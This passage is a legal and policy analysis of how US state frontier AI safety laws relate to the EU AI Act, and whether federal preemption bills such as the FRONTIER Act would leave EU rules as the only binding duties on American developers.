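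| Feature of the state laws | Earlier American source | EU counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 FLOP | President Biden's executive order of 2023; SB 1047 | 10^25 FLOP |
| Published safety framework | Company policies since 2023 | Framework for the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Public report at release | Company system cards | Confidential Model Report |
| Numerical test for catastrophe | Earlier state bills, most with a limit of 100 deaths | No number of deaths or dollars |
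| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047; California expert report | EU whistleblower directive |
| 72-hour incident reports in New York and Illinois | SB 1047 | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Annual audit in Illinois | SB 1047 | Outside evaluation of models under the Code |

The computation threshold is the clearest evidence against the idea that the states copied the EU. The AI Act was already in force with a threshold of 10^25 operations when California wrote its law, yet California and other states use a higher number. CSIS traces that number to President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

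The California expert report influenced SB 53 more directly than the EU rules did. Newsom commissioned it after his veto, and it was published in June 2025, while the bill was before the legislature. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) calls the law partly a product of the group's recommendations. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* credits the report with the law's focus on transparency and whistleblowers. The report also favoured outside evaluation of models, and legislators added such a requirement in July but later removed it. The final EU Code, which has its own rules on outside evaluators, also appeared in July, but the California report had already given legislators a domestic reason to add the requirement.

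Three similarities are consistent with European influence but are not strong evidence of it. SB 53's normal deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, which is also the Code's longest, but 15 days is a common period. According to CSIS, SB 53 was the first of the state bills to add loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks. The Code lists that risk too, though AI researchers had warned about it for years. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose that the legislature extend the law to smaller developers, a weaker version of the Commission's power to designate models, but legislators dropped that clause.

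One definition is a closer match. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The European Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023 used almost the same three phrases, although the final AI Act replaced the term "foundation model". Stanford University researchers had introduced the term in 2021 with a similar definition, so legislators in California and the EU may both have borrowed from them.

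Some people were also involved in both efforts. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and, shortly after its veto, chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and a co-author of the California report. CSIS concludes that the American and European rules evolved together and that a Brussels effect is unlikely to explain their similarity. This seems right for the main structure of SB 53, but because the rules evolved together, the origin of any single clause is hard to establish.

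New York and Illinois both copied California. METR (2026) doesn't discuss New York's RAISE Act separately in its guide to the frontier AI laws because the act is so similar to California's SB 53. A pending Massachusetts bill uses the same thresholds. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* had suggested that SB 53 might become a national benchmark, as California's vehicle emission standards did. This "California effect" among state legislatures is much easier to document than a Brussels effect.

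The privacy lawyer Fine, writing for the IAPP, notes that many people expected the AI Act to inspire other laws, as the GDPR had inspired California's privacy law. But CEPA, a Washington research centre, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and described Peru, which has two AI laws on the European model, as the exception.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was less likely than China to copy the Act. They also described how a de facto effect could lead to a de jure one, since companies that already follow EU rules have less to lose from similar rules at home. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom partly fits this description. The company had committed to the Code and asked California to accept that as compliance with state law. California refused, so the EU rules led to lobbying but put no European text in the statute.

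### American influence on Brussels

The United States influenced the EU's rules at least as much as the reverse. Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to CSIS, the order gave the negotiators a benchmark for their own computation threshold, although they chose a lower number.

The Code's central requirement also began as American company practice. OpenAI credits California-based METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic published the first company policy under that name. The Code keeps the basic method, in which a company defines dangerous levels of ability in advance and links each to safeguards. It adds duties that the companies had mostly not accepted, such as outside evaluation and full reports to a regulator.

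American state lawmakers have sometimes sought stricter rules than the EU's. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Governor Newsom vetoed it, so the EU never had to respond to a stricter American law.

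Illinois could be the next source of influence on the Code. Signatories to the Code check for themselves each year whether they followed their frameworks, while Illinois will have an independent auditor do it. The first Illinois audit results will come too late for the Code's first two-yearly review, which should fall around July 2027.

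## What would remain if Congress preempted state AI laws

The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, but Congress could override the law that requires them before then. Opponents of federal preemption can argue that this would leave the European Commission as the only authority with binding rules for American frontier developers. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Within the United States, only states impose standing safety duties on frontier developers.
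2. Federal preemption would remove those duties.
3. Congress would put nothing in their place.
4. Therefore only the EU's rules would bind American frontier developers.

The argument that preemption would leave no rules in place comes mostly from its critics. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress has stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The sponsors of the leading House bill reject the argument because their bill would create federal duties. The argument also applies only to some federal actions, since neither a president nor an agency can simply cancel a state statute.

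### Attempts to override state laws without replacing them

The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have blocked, for ten years, nearly every state law written specifically for AI. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, that it would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

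President Trump turned to measures that don't need Congress when he signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

The order can't void a state law by itself, because it only instructs federal agencies unless a statute gives it more force. The task force has to sue and persuade a court that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or with the Constitution, for example by burdening interstate commerce too heavily. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, who wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

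Federal pressure can change state law without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a lighter law. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a frontier AI bill with California's thresholds. The White House told the state Senate's majority leader in a February letter that it considered the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Legislators in both states may have had their own reasons, so the lawsuits and the letter probably explain only part of these outcomes.

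Two further federal steps in 2026 have no direct effect on state law. On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that a federal law displaces a state law although Congress never said so. A policy statement only sets out how an agency reads the law, and a court could reject the FTC's reading. It is hard to see which federal scheme would conflict with a duty to publish a safety framework.

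### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, it would have imposed federal duties on companies with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

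These duties resembled California's, with some additions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have checked each company every six months, and penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The audits and the freeze on state laws would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The third premise was therefore false for this draft, at least until about 2029.

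If the draft had become law, American developers would probably have had to publish summaries of their training data only under EU rules. Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, which requires such summaries, among the laws that the draft would displace, and the draft's own frontier rules concerned catastrophic risk.

Trade groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, and unions and consumer groups opposed it (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to drop the preemption clause (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026).

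### The case for a single standard

Companies and Republican sponsors argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American AI while China moves ahead. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

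The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in judging the few that apply only to frontier developers. Only three states have such laws, and New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. A large developer must still file separate statements, meet different reporting deadlines and, from 2028, pay for an Illinois audit, but these costs are small for a company with billions in revenue. The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction about future laws, because the next state could choose different definitions.

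Bullock gives a better reason for a federal law, which is that the states lack the means to regulate frontier AI well. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards but gives no agency the power to define them. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards. He also notes that xAI meets SB 53 with a bare framework that describes its practices in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

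He still judged the June draft "net-negative" because it would displace too many state laws. One problem was the phrase "specifically regulating," because courts might look at what a state law does in practice rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that California could not avoid federal preemption by banning the sale of certain meat when it had no power to regulate the slaughterhouses directly. By the same reasoning, a state law that requires chatbots to treat children safely might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

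Bullock was more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable. Because Congress passes AI laws far less easily than states do, he feared that the draft would lock in rules written for 2026. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which a federal audit rule displaces only state audit rules.

### The duties in the FRONTIER Act

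The sponsors split up their package and introduced its frontier rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It covers models above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and divides their developers into three tiers. The financial tests look back over 36 months and include affiliates. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
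|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year; summarise risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Have a licensed organisation assess whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

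These tests would reclassify some companies. A start-up with $60 million in revenue over three years and $1.2 billion in AI spending is an ordinary frontier developer in California but would be a large one under the federal bill. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $800 million on AI over the same three years would be large only in California.

The federal assessment of very large developers would go further than anything the states require. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while the federal assessor would judge whether the promises and safeguards are good enough. The bill defines "acceptable" mitigation as mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that promised one week of testing for biological risks and did it would pass in Illinois, but the federal assessor could find that a week was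 too short and recommend a month. The company would have 14 days to describe its response. Commerce Department regulations would determine when a correction becomes mandatory.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. Its definition covers theft of a model's parameters and loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. The July attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably qualify if the models were above the compute threshold. It was probably not reportable under SB 53, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covered it.

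The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation. A company that went a year without the required framework could owe $365 million, close to the $392 million the Commission could fine OpenAI based on its 2025 revenue. The federal attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, but a federal case would put the state's case on hold.

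Under Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the secretary made a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison. The Commission has a similar emergency power over models on the European market, but its authority over laboratory experiments is much weaker because of the AI Act's research exemption.

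The bill is narrower than the AI Act in other respects. It does not cover harmful manipulation or copyright. It allows the Commerce Department to raise the compute threshold but not to lower it, so officials couldn't extend the rules to a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

### What Section 9(b) would remove

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. This is close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock wanted, and much narrower than the June draft. But unlike the June freeze, it has no expiry date, so it might add to his worry that rules will be frozen in 2026.

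The bill's preemption clause covers "new" state laws, but the bill doesn't define "new". *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that the clause targets. California could still argue that SB 53 isn't new because its duties have been in force since January 2026. A court might give the sponsors' summary some weight, but the enacted text would count for more. If California won, SB 53 would survive alongside the federal law, and only later state laws would be preempted.

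Even on the sponsors' reading, some state rules would probably remain. Protection for employees who report dangers falls outside the three areas, and so does AB 2013, unless a court decided that its training summaries concern catastrophic risk. A flat ban on releasing dangerous models also falls outside them because it does not require disclosures, audits or incident reports, so New York could perhaps bring back the one it dropped in 2026. Developers would reply that such a ban conflicts with the federal system as a whole, since the bill has the Secretary of Commerce decide when a model is too dangerous.

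The bill would also create a gap in time. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while most federal duties begin later. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, the federal system would start like this:

- By 28 August 2027, the Commerce Department must issue the minimum requirements for frameworks and set up the channel for incident reports.
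- On 1 March 2028, large developers must have published their frameworks, hired their first auditors and registered.
- Assessments of very large developers begin a year after the department licenses the first organisation able to do them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, states could no longer demand incident reports, and for up to six months the federal government would have no channel to receive them. There might also be no American law requiring a safety framework for up to a year. The Commission would then have the only enforceable rules on both subjects, so the "only Brussels" argument could be true for a while. Congress could avoid this by delaying Section 9 until the federal duties apply.

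### Trahan's floor

On 19 November Trahan released a new summary of the bill, in which floor preemption replaces Section 9(b), so stricter state laws would remain in force. She has not published the full text.

The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to Politico. Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Obernolte has long supported preemption, and with only a federal floor he would lose most of what he wanted from the bargain, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

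A federal floor also requires someone to decide which law is stricter. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is plainly weaker than a federal 72-hour deadline. But if a state required reports within 48 hours, and only for incidents that injured someone, its law would be faster than the federal one but cover fewer incidents. A court could compare the deadlines and definitions separately or compare the two laws as a whole, and the two approaches might lead to different answers.

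The July bill's duties would match or exceed most of what the three states now require on frameworks, audits and incident reports, so making them a floor would at first affect state duties much as a ceiling would. The main difference would come later, because a floor would let a state respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

### Prospects in the new Congress

H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

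From January 2027, Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The firm expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Trump remains president.

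Neither party can pass its preferred bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass a floor, meaning a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. If Trump vetoed a floor because it kept those laws, an override would take two-thirds of both chambers, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He could also sign it, since he has asked for a federal standard, but it would not give him the single rulebook he wants. Republicans can no longer pass a ceiling, which would block stricter state laws, without Democratic votes. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, had already concluded in June that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

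Trahan's bill may not be the one that advances. Before the election, Axios expected a Democratic House to work from the party's own AI framework. A quick federal law therefore looks unlikely, and the state laws will probably still apply in mid-2027. The annual defence bill could change this, since it usually passes and members attach unrelated measures to it, but the additions to this year's bill that Lau and colleagues describe concern chip exports.

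### The argument in four cases

The table applies the argument to a large American developer that sells its frontier model in both the United States and the EU. The second row follows the sponsors' reading of Section 9(b).

| Case | State duties specific to frontier AI | Federal duties specific to frontier AI | EU duties | Does only Brussels bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling preemption, no federal duties | None | None | GPAI and systemic-risk duties | Yes |
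| Ceiling preemption with the FRONTIER Act's duties | Probably whistleblower protection | Reports, framework, audits, assessments, emergency orders | The same | No, except perhaps in the first year |
| Floor preemption | Any that are stricter than the federal ones | FRONTIER Act duties, probably expanded | The same | No |
| No statute | California now; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | None | The same | No |

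The argument works fully only in the first case, the version the Senate rejected 99 to 1 and a Democratic Congress is least likely to revive. In the second case, the developer's two main regulators would be the Commerce Department and the Commission. Commerce would have the stronger position on unreleased models, but the Commission would still be the only one to require companies to have a copyright policy and assess harmful manipulation.

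Models trained with more compute than the EU's threshold but less than the states' higher one already have frontier duties only in Europe. The FRONTIER Act would not change this, because it would copy the states' threshold.

The conclusion would be too optimistic for models that stay out of Europe. If Congress preempted the state laws and put nothing in their place, no frontier law would bind a company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it only in the United States. The same would be true of a research model that never leaves the laboratory, if the AI Act's research exemption covers it.

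### Other law that would still apply

Preemption bills usually leave general state law in place. Section 9(c) of the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves state laws that don't target AI developers, as well as rules for companies that use AI, protections for children and the states' own purchasing rules. Someone injured by a product built on an unsafe model could still sue, and a state attorney general could still act against a company that lied to customers about its safety testing.

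General law would still bind developers, so the EU would not be the only source of binding rules, but it would be a weaker substitute for the frontier laws. A lawsuit normally follows an injury, while SB 53 applies before one. Consumer law punishes false statements, but without a duty to publish a framework, a company could avoid that liability by publishing nothing. General law also would not require companies to give state officials a summary of the risks from their internal models.

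The federal government can also act without an AI statute. The June export control order against Anthropic barred only foreign nationals, but Bullock writes that in practice it forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. Export controls let the government intervene, but they don't give companies a set of duties to read in advance and follow. Anthropic had no procedure for contesting the order before it took effect. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though an administration could still claim to be acting on other grounds.

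### Other countries' laws

Like the EU's law, South Korea's AI Basic Act covers foreign companies whose conduct affects the country's market or users. It has applied since 22 January 2026 and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Its safety duties for the most advanced systems start at 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in California. Developers of those systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

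South Korea's rules, as well as the EU's, would therefore still legally bind American developers. But South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The maximum EU fine for OpenAI, based on its 2025 revenue, is nearly 20,000 times as large. The South Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the penalty for ignoring the order is the same small fine. A company might comply anyway to protect its reputation and its Korean customers.

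China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, including security assessments and registration. These rules have little effect on the leading American developers, which don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and has no fines for developers. The European Commission is currently the only foreign regulator that can enforce detailed duties on frontier developers, require access to their models and impose fines large enough to matter to them.

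### Whom the EU rules protect

The AI Act protects the EU's market and the people in it. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", and the Commission can withdraw a model only from the EU. If the Commission found that a chatbot helped criminals attack hospitals, it could order the developer to fix or withdraw the chatbot in Germany, but the company could go on selling the same version in Ohio. American officials would have no right to see the Commission's file.

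Americans would still benefit from the EU's rules on testing and security, because a developer can hardly confine those measures to Europe. The EU's incident reports would not help them in the same way, because they go to the AI Office in Brussels. If a stolen American model caused harm in Texas, SB 53 would require the developer to report it to California's emergency office as well. Without SB 53 or a federal replacement, the developer might have to report the theft to European officials within five days but not to any American authority.

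The EU also decides how strictly to apply its rules, and Washington's tariff threats give it a reason to be lenient. American voters can vote out a state attorney general or a member of Congress who neglects AI safety, but they have no vote on European commissioners.
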